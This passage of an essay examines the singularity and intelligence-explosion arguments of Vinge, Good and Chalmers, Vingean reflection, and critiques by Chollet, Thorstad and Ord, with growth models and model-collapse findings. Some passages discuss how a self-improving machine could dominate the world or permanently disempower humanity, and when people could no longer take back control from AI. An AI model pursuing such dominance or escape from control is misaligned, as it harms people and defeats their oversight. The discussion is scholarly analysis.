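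The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies to change much in the physical world, so it would have to work largely at their pace. Vinge still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be "ever so much safer".

Physics sets firmer limits. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that relativity almost certainly forbids signals faster than light, and that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. He also cited a computing problem that no ordinary or quantum computer can solve efficiently. People discovered these limits without knowing what future machines would look like. Vinge had suggested that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure its success. He conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that are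 unattainable.

Chaos also limits prediction. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of about 244 million, enough to turn an error the width of an atom into one the width of a disk. No mind, however intelligent, could predict the ball's path much further. Measuring its position a thousand times more finely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

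These limits rule out some futures but leave many others open. We can infer from physics that posthuman beings will not travel faster than light, but not whether they will look after people.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's main point, that a mind with human-level cognition can understand higher minds at least in general terms. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the same might be true of a superhuman one. Vinge found it fairly easy to imagine that its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's and would simply draw on extraordinarily good intuition. He also granted that people should think about what superhumans would be like, and said that in a slow takeoff doing so would be "a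 matter of life and death".

### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky later made the claim more exact and called it Vingean uncertainty. Arbital, an online reference work for which he wrote about the safety of advanced AI, explains it with his example of Deep Blue. Nobody could predict Deep Blue's exact moves without playing chess as well as it did, so its programmers had to give up predicting them in order to build a program that played better than they did. The Arbital page *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one where perfect play is out of reach.

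Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would choose moves that led towards winning. A weak player facing it can be almost sure of losing without knowing how. As the program gets stronger, the result becomes easier to predict, even though its next move becomes harder to predict.

Arbital shows how odd this is with an imaginary second player, RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and you, its opponent, have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

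The difference also appears when a move surprises you. Deep Blue plays a move only if its search rates that move above all the others, so if it plays one you thought poor, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue picks the same move at random, the move is probably bad, and you should expect to win sooner. People can't work out the rest of the game from the probabilities of the moves, as a perfect reasoner could, so they have to judge the likely result from what they know about the player's aim and skill.

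This view keeps Vinge's claim that people can't predict the exact actions of a smarter mind. If they could say in advance what a superhuman scientist would discover, they could make the discovery themselves. But the view drops his claim that an opaque wall hides the future, and Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. Even when an agent's goal is unknown, some of its methods may be recognisable. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

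Such a forecast is easier in chess than it would be elsewhere. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, whereas a superintelligence's goals might be unknown or different from those its makers intended. The forecast also depends on one player being stronger than the other. If two programs of equal strength play each other, a weaker onlooker can predict neither the moves nor the winner. Finally, chess limits what a program can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. People would not know the limits of what a superintelligence could do in the world.

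### Trusting a smarter successor

The same reasoning creates a problem for a machine that designs a smarter successor. The designer cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, so it must approve the design on more general grounds, by establishing something of the form "whatever action the successor takes, the goal will still be safe". Yudkowsky's circle called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. Human makers would face the same difficulty in meeting Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile.

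Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) that the standard model of a rational agent does not fit an agent evaluating a smarter successor. In the standard model, an agent chooses by working out the consequences of every option. To evaluate a successor this way, it would have to work out what the successor would do in every case, so it would already have to be as smart as the successor. They therefore review research on agents that take an action only after formally proving that it is safe.

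Proving that a successor is safe is difficult if it uses the same logical system as its designer. To approve the successor, the designer would like to prove that any action the system proves safe really is safe. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, shows that a system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy. The designer could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor would have to choose a weaker one still, and reasoning power would shrink with each generation.

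Fallenstein and Soares used formal proof as the best available model of reasoning about an agent without predicting what it will do, though they did not expect real machines to rely entirely on proofs. The obstacle shows that even a very careful reasoner has trouble justifying complete trust in a mind that uses the same methods. It is not evidence that people could not understand a superhuman world.

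### The case that no mind is out of reach

A reader's comment on Arbital's page about Vinge's Principle raises the more basic objection that Deep Blue follows instructions, so a person could in theory carry them out on paper and get its exact move. In practice this would take too long, because Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. A person who examined one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of the search, and over a thousand years to reproduce three minutes.

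The novelist Greg Egan and the physicist David Deutsch use this possibility in principle as an argument against Vinge. Any computer above a threshold called universality can, with enough time and memory, carry out any computation that any other computer can. Egan has suggested that minds have a similar threshold and that humans are already above it. On this view, other beings might think faster or remember more, but a patient person with a large enough notebook could understand whatever they had to say. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. In his view, better technology could make up for what they lack in speed and memory.

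If Egan and Deutsch are right, the comparison with a dog does not hold, because a human mind is above the threshold and a dog's is below it. A human mind would therefore gain from running faster, even though a dog's would gain little. Vinge's weak superhumanity would still be possible, but no mind would be of the higher kind his argument needed.

The computing half of the argument is well established, but the step from computing to understanding is less secure. Someone who worked through Deep Blue's program by hand would get the right move but might have no idea why it was good. Searle's argument about rules and symbols relies on the same gap. Deutsch's claim about explanations would close it, but this is a philosophical thesis supported by the reach of human science so far, not a theorem like the one about computers.

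Even if universality holds, it may be of little practical use against a mind like the prisoner in Vinge's locked house, who thinks far faster than the people outside. A writer in the 1998 thread *Re: The Singularity* believed that people could understand a superintelligence, but conceded that their understanding might be out of date by the time it came. He compared the problem to using an early personal-computer chip to crack codes that a far faster chip changed every day. People might eventually understand every decision without being able to foresee any of them in time.

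### Vinge's own forecasts

Much of what Vinge predicted was about the approach to the Singularity. Those predictions are consistent with the future beyond it being unknowable, since a person can forecast the date of an event without knowing what will follow. The same is true of the rough ranking of outcomes he gave in September 1998, while calling such bets "really foolish". He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff from networks of many small devices, and the next most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would fail to manage complex software.

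One of these forecasts has aged fairly well. Vinge proposed watching how people build very large systems. If programmers still specified every step, he would bet against the Singularity. If "biological approaches" with less predictable results took over, the Singularity was probably coming, and the most powerful systems might look more like animals than machines within ten or fifteen years. Developers now train their leading AI systems from data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, which is close to what he described. This supports his judgement about the approach but has no bearing on what can be known after the Singularity.

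Vinge's statements about the world after the Singularity are harder to reconcile with the word "unknowable". In his 1993 essay, he predicts faster progress, a continuing use for minds of roughly human ability, and selves that merge and divide. He also urges people to set initial conditions that will make the outcome less hostile. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that if nothing beyond the event could be anticipated, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of reaching it to another. Vinge's advice therefore makes sense only if the outcome is at least partly predictable. He half admitted the inconsistency when he wrote that he liked to speculate about the posthuman world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

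The mild version, that progress would be harder to understand than before, is consistent with all of these forecasts, but many of Vinge's critics could accept it too. The strong version did not disappear. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, his summary of Vinge's 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, Brand writes that Vinge expected a transformation so profound that "the other side of it is unknowable".

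### Crossing without noticing

In 2026, according to The Week, Bostrom told Business Insider that it might be impossible to know exactly when people had entered the Singularity. He compared this to falling into a black hole, where someone can "glide over" the event horizon and be cut off from the rest of the universe for ever while everything still looks the same as before.

The physics is right for a large enough black hole, where nothing in particular happens to a traveller at the horizon. But Bostrom, like Altman, means the point of no return, and people could pass that without losing foresight. They might become unable to take back control from AI while they could still forecast the following year well, or find the future baffling while they could still change course. Bostrom's picture is also far from Vinge's, in which the old rules vanish "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

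In his 2025 post about the event horizon, which Fortune (2025) quotes, Altman added that things were so far "much less weird" than they seemingly should be. If people can cross the horizon without noticing, ordinary life is not evidence for or against his claim that we have crossed it, because life could look the same either way. Better evidence would be whether people could still withdraw AI from the work they have given it, and what they would lose by doing so.

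In 1998 Michael Lorrey suggested that nobody would ever cross the Singularity. As people improved their own minds they would see further ahead, so it would always lie in the future, like a receding horizon. Vinge agreed that it would look this way to a person who became greater than human. He still preferred the word "Singularity", because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and doubted that someone who went through it would remain the same person in any useful sense. He wrote that one might say an embryo has merely been enhanced into a child, but the change is too great for "horizon" to seem the right word. Lorrey's argument also applies only to people whose minds improve along with the technology, since anyone else would see no further than before.

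## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good stated his argument in a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, broke it into steps so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that most intelligent human as he or she is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

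1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive within centuries, give or take one more.

Chalmers chose these loose dates to make the premises easier to defend. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

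Every step also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational, since people or machines may not want to build a successor, or somebody may prevent them. The definition has to be this narrow because if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be trivially true. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle. An AI+ might decide, for example, that creating a successor was against its own interests. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop the development of such systems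 for fear that a foreign power would build them first, which is Vinge's argument from competition.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the paper and then 26 commentaries on it. In a reply also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about four authors who thought a singularity likely, eleven or so who were sympathetic, three mild sceptics and seven wholehearted ones. Only three of the seven examined his argument in detail. Hanson, by contrast, objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce the intelligence it described anyway. Chalmers answered that scores rising by three points a decade would add 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

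### Human-level AI

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce a person's behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, since its parts interact according to laws, and that people will be able to emulate it within centuries. The emulation would count as AI because it would behave much as a human does.

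Penrose objects that the brain, though a mechanical system, exploits quantum processes no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that exploits the same processes, since the argument requires an artificial system but not necessarily a conventional computer. He sets aside Searle's objection, which is about understanding, by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. He accepts one possible objection, that nonphysical processes might help to drive the brain and engineers might be unable to copy them. He sees little evidence for such processes but does not consider the matter settled.

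His second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, objected that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Its appearance on Earth is therefore weak evidence that the process was easy. Chalmers accepted that this and similar worries made the evolutionary argument secondary. The emulation argument does not depend on how likely intelligence was to evolve, because it starts from brains that already exist.

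### From human-level AI to AI+

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If such a method produces the first AI, people will soon extend it and get AI+. Most of this follows from the definition, so the remaining question is whether the method that produces AI will be extendible.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be improved to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one, since getting better at reproducing does not give people more intelligent children. Brain emulation is doubtful too, because copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Emulation is Chalmers's best support for the first premise, but it gives little direct support to the second, so he has to add that emulated brains, running fast or in large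 numbers, would help researchers find another method. Machine learning looks much more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the second premise looks stronger now than it would if emulation were the only route to human-level AI.

An opponent could still argue that human intelligence is at a ceiling, or on a local peak with no easy path upwards. Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution stopped so close to the limit. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended for ever, but Chalmers pointed out that the second premise needs only a small extension, enough to pass the most intelligent human.

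François Chollet, creator of the Keras deep-learning library, made a more radical objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence suited to a particular situation. He sees a brain as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks the environment is currently the bottleneck, so a better brain in the same surroundings would not achieve much more.

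Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded as the Singularity Institute. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that people face only the problems of a world with regular patterns, where some methods are more general than others.

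He illustrates this with rules for predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is perfect for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession adjusts its prediction after each toss. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is one half before any tosses, five-sixths after four heads in a row, and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a couple of hundred tosses it does nearly as well as the fixed rule on the 73 per cent coin, and it can also handle a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. A person is more general still. If the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails, a person would notice the pattern, while Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads. Greater generality doesn't help on a perfectly random coin, but it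 makes the predictions only slightly worse.

Chollet also asked whether a human brain would survive in the body of an octopus, and pointed out that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky doubted that the octopus example mattered, since people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learned to fly aircraft and walk on the Moon. He argued that evolution had no reason to build into the brain what a child's surroundings always provided, so the children's failure is not evidence about what an engineer could build in. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and overtook human masters after three days of playing against itself.

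Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. His Go example is weaker against the claim that the environment is the bottleneck, because Go is an unusually easy environment to learn from. The rules determine every legal move and every winner, so a computer can run through millions of complete games, whereas a machine learning chemistry would have to wait for experiments. When commentators who stressed culture and the body raised a similar objection, Chalmers replied that designers could give an AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems. That is enough for the second premise, which requires only a machine somewhat beyond the best human. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expects intelligence to keep rising as civilisation and AI advance, but at a linear pace. If so, his main disagreement is with the third premise.

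### Whether intelligence is one scale

The argument places humans, machines and mice on a single scale of intelligence. This has some basis among people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists infer a general factor they call g. Other researchers regard g as a statistical artefact. Even if g is real, abilities that are correlated in people need not be correlated in machines, and a program can be excellent at calculation but hopeless at judging character.

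Chalmers answers that the argument needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, G, which does not have to be intelligence. It could be programming ability. People must be able to create a system with more G than they have, and more G must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. If human programmers can write a program that is 10 per cent better at programming than they are, and the proportion holds, that program can write one at least 10 per cent better than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, programming ability would be more than a hundred times the human level.

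This preserves the form of the argument but narrows its conclusion. People hope for or fear an explosion in programming ability because of its effects on things like curing diseases and waging war, so a second capacity, H, has to rise along with G. Chalmers calls the possibility that H won't rise with G a correlation obstacle. He finds the link plausible for the ability to do science and less so for the capacity to be happy, although better designers might at least be better at creating happy systems. Each link needs its own evidence. An AI might become extraordinarily good at writing AI software while remaining an average biologist, in which case the explosion would be real but much less important than Good supposed.

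The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, which seems a sufficient answer. Measurement is a more serious problem for the third premise, because the argument there is about how much intelligence grows.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise introduces Good's feedback loop. Chalmers supports it with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A designer who is 10 per cent more intelligent can create systems 10 per cent more intelligent than the earlier designer could. Chalmers needs this to hold only for one kind of system, and only for the number of generations needed to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

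He also describes how the thesis might fail. A 10 per cent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table sets the human designers at 1 and adds a case in between, where the gains shrink more slowly.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
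| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| Eventually | No limit | No limit | Never above 1.22 |

In the last column each gain is half the one before, so the machines never stop improving but gain only about 21 per cent in total. In the middle column each gain is a tenth divided by the generation number. There is no ceiling, but the machines need about 620 generations to reach double the human level and about sixty billion billion to reach a hundred times that level. An opponent of the third premise therefore only has to show that returns shrink quickly enough, not that intelligence has an upper limit.

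McDermott argued that the shrinking series exposed a logical flaw in Chalmers's argument. Chalmers replied that he had already excluded such a series by defining each generation as more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount. His reply is logically correct, but the argument then depends on every generation being able to produce a successor that much more intelligent than itself, which eventually stops being possible in McDermott's series.

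Speed could make up for some of this. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, argued in 1985 that faster machines would shorten the time needed to design the next ones. If computing speed doubles after every two years of a designer's work, and the designers run on the new computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically separate from an intelligence explosion. Physics rules out infinite speed, but he expects machines could still far exceed human speed. He argues that even if intelligence soon stopped increasing, a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be many levels above people.

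A speed explosion would produce Vinge's weak superhumanity, which would be dramatic enough. But the argument for it has its own proportionality assumption, that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last, designers who are twice as fast still need two years for each doubling, and the explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth.

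### Whether cleverer systems are better designers

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2021 that being intelligent does not confer the ability to build something more intelligent. Human experience so far supports him. The most intelligent people alive do not know how to make a more intelligent brain, and parents whose children are more intelligent than they are did not design them that way.

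Chiang's point reveals a weakness in Good's reasoning. Chalmers defines AI+ as AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, then supposes that a machine more intelligent than its creator is a better designer than its creator. But the creator of an AI+ would almost certainly be an organisation with thousands of staff, extensive equipment and access to earlier published work. A machine could be more intelligent than each of those people and still be a worse designer than all of them together. The natural reply is that machines can be copied, so one AI+ could soon become an organisation of them, provided there is enough hardware to run the copies and the work divides well among many similar minds.

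Chalmers could also answer by defining G as design ability itself. A system with more G would then be a better designer by definition. The proportionality thesis would still need evidence, though, because the difficulty of the next improvement might increase by more than the designer's ability does.

Chalmers offers Alan Turing as evidence. He says a relatively small difference in ability between Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. A large gain at that point does not show that later gains will be as large. He also objects that the argument shifts from intelligence to design ability.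 Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. If the comparison is in design ability alone, the gap between Turing and an average person was not small, and it isn't obvious that his machines could design anything.

These criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little positive support. Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case for it. He also relayed a parody from a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody expects. Chalmers suggested that the pupils' brains set limits that lead to diminishing returns, and that a defender of Good could argue that AI design is different. It may well be,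 since engineers can enlarge a computer but teachers can't enlarge a pupil's brain. Since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, that form can't establish the conclusion without facts about AI design.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad doubts that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level.

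He begins with how much growth an intelligence explosion requires. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity at a definite date. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Real quantities have seemed to grow this way for a while and then stopped doing so. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that, under a well-known 1960 model, it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

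Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that growth in machine intelligence would last. The first is that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. The second is that ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Economists have measured this decline in research productivity in several fields, including chip-making. Thorstad argues that it comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so it would affect artificial researchers too. This is his most important point, but it doesn't by itself show that progress would slow down, because better machines would also supply more research effort. The result depends on whether the difficulty of finding ideas or the research effort grows faster.

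The third reason is bottlenecks. If a tenth of a computation can't be sped up, the whole can't become more than ten times faster, however fast the rest runs. The same applies to a research programme that needs new factories, mined materials and power stations. The fourth reason is that each route eventually reaches physical limits. Thorstad notes that the best chips use transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.

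The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects most readers to find implausible. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

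This last argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale. The survey measured chess and Go by Elo ratings, and Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers made the general point in 2010, writing that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it does not. Since neither side can settle the dispute by choosing a convenient scale, a better measure would be how much useful AI research a system can do, because that research helps produce the next generation.

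Thorstad then turns to Bostrom, who wrote that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. To get a curve that reaches infinity, Bostrom also assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve.

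Bostrom supported this with Moore's Law. If computers doubled in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, improving them must have become easier in this way. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, because chip-makers had to increase their research enormously to keep up the pace, and that capacity is not intelligence. With these corrections, the history suggests that improvement became harder. Thorstad also rejects Bostrom's other reasons. An AI might read the whole Library of Congress or run on faster hardware, but he sees no reason to think that either would lead to superintelligence. A single software insight might also be enough, but he says this restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

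Part of Thorstad's case doesn't apply to Chalmers, because it is strongest against an explosion that takes hours or months, and Chalmers allowed decades. If each generation took a year and improved on the last by 10 per cent, machines would pass a hundred times the starting level in 49 years, without hyperbolic growth. Thorstad and Chalmers agree, however, that shrinking returns could stop this slower process as well as the faster one.

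Bostrom and Yudkowsky's best-known argument for existential risk relies on a fast intelligence explosion to explain how one machine could become powerful enough to dominate the world. Without it, Thorstad argues, those who warn of such a risk have to show how less powerful systems could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, and why anyone should act now against a danger that may be distant. He welcomes attempts to do this but does not think they have succeeded. His doubts do not rule out an explosion, as he says himself, but they shift the burden of proof from skeptics, where Vinge had left it, to advocates.

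### Learning from their own output

A newer objection comes from experiments with machines that help improve themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, found that self-training works when the answers can be checked, as in mathematics and computer code, and degrades otherwise. The typical failures it lists include model collapse, in which a model gets worse as it trains on its own output, and self-confirming loops, in which a model rewards itself for its own mistakes.

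A simple example shows how collapse can happen. Suppose a model represents people's heights as a bell curve. It draws 100 heights from the curve, replaces the curve with one fitted to them, and repeats. A small sample tends to miss the extremes, so with the usual formula, which averages squared distances from the sample's own mean, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent each round. It falls to about 37 per cent of the original after 100 rounds and to less than 1 per cent after 500. The model ends up generating nearly identical heights. The loop can't correct this because it takes in no new measurements of real people. One fresh sample of real heights would repair much of the damage.

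Language models show a related weakness when they review their own work. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that, without outside feedback, these models largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. Another study in the survey, of literary translation by nine models, found that revision mostly improved fluency and style and improved faithfulness to the original much less. Most newer systems therefore use an outside check, such as running the code or passing the answer to a formal solver.

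These results count against the idea that a machine could reach superintelligence by thinking in isolation, but they leave open what happens when it has a reliable outside signal. AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on games it played against itself and did not collapse, because the rules of Go decided who had won. Some AI research offers signals nearly as clear, such as whether a program runs faster or a new model scores better on problems it has not seen. Other parts offer no such signal. Chen and colleagues identify choosing which research problems are worth pursuing as the step that keeps people involved, and no test suite can score that choice in advance. They also warn that their papers are a sample, most of them only months old, and that outsiders can see the most advanced work inside frontier companies only when the companies publish it.

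The findings therefore add a condition to the proportionality thesis. Each generation has to design a better successor and also recognise that it is better. If machines improve at designing faster than at judging designs, they will produce many candidates but be unable to identify which to keep.

Outside signals also take time. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, modelled an agent that makes discoveries by choosing hypotheses and testing them. Luuk defines intelligence as the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with an intelligence of 0.9 makes a productive choice 91 per cent of the time, and an agent with 0.1 does so 19 per cent of the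 time. The first is nine times as intelligent by this measure but finds productive hypotheses only 4.8 times as often. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in laboratory work, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster, as in purely digital work.

Much of the model's result follows from its assumptions. It caps intelligence at perfect choice from a fixed pool of hypotheses, and a clever agent cannot think of new ones or invent tests that need fewer resources. Still, it shows how more intelligence can yield less than proportionate progress, even when good ideas are plentiful. Luuk accepts that the constraint is much weaker in digital fields. Much AI research is digital, though training a large model to test an idea takes time.

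The dispute is mainly about the third premise, and in particular the proportionality thesis within it. A sceptic can accept human-level AI, and even machines somewhat more capable than the best human, and still expect the gains to shrink as they do in the last column of the table. Chalmers similarly wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on that thesis and on the structure of the space of possible minds, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on them. Good's reasoning and Thorstad's doubts cannot settle the matter without measurements of how quickly improvements in AI become harder to find and how much research each improvement adds.

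## Whether research returns could sustain a runaway

Chalmers's third premise depends on whether research effort can outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Economists have studied this question in farming, medicine and chip-making, and some have adapted their equations to AI research.

### The growth equation

Much of this work starts from a model of invention that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Toby Ord of Oxford University explains how to apply it to AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given computer. Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware never changes. When A doubles, the same computers can run the equivalent of twice as many researchers.

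Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the pace of discovery, because they duplicate one another's work. Economists write λ (lambda) for the gain from extra effort, so that doubling the effort multiplies the pace by 2^λ. They write β (beta) for the loss as ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. The difference, λ − β, is d in the equation

dA/dt = k·A^(1+d)

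where dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment and k sets the starting pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k·A^d. Whenever A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^d, so the next doubling takes 2^−d times as long as the one before.

If d is above zero, growth accelerates. If d is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If d is below zero, growth continues but slows. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

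| | d = 0.5 | d = 0 | d = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Ten doublings in all (about a thousandfold) | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |
| Endless doublings | 41 months | No limit | No limit |

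With d = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, so on paper A reaches infinity by then.

When d is close to zero, its sign matters less than these examples suggest. A thousandfold improvement takes about seven and a half years at d = 0.1, ten years at d = 0 and fourteen years at d = −0.1. An observer would need years of accurate measurements to tell these cases apart.

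Ord points out that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion of labour, with ever more researchers of the same ability. He treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use some of its effort to make itself more intelligent.

### Why no real curve would reach infinity

In the accelerating example, the 21st doubling would take less than nine hours and the 31st about sixteen minutes. AI would have to invent, train and test a better version of itself each time. Well before then, it would probably run into other limits. Silicon chips can do only so much computation per unit of energy, neural networks may have a best possible design, and some skills require data that nobody has collected. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes a real quantity will go to infinity. Modelers use the equation for the period before the limits matter, as biologists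 use exponential growth for the early spread of a population.

Ord adds a less familiar limit, which he calls the generation time: the time the feedback loop takes to get from one improved system to the next. If a loop can never take less than a week, only a finite number of loops fit into any finite period. Each loop adds a finite amount, so A stays finite over that period, however large the improvements become.

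A runaway could reach infinity only if its loops shortened quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Loops of one month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on take two months in total, but loops of one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on have no finite total, even though they also shrink towards zero. Solomonoff's speed explosion follows the first pattern. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any real loop could keep this up.

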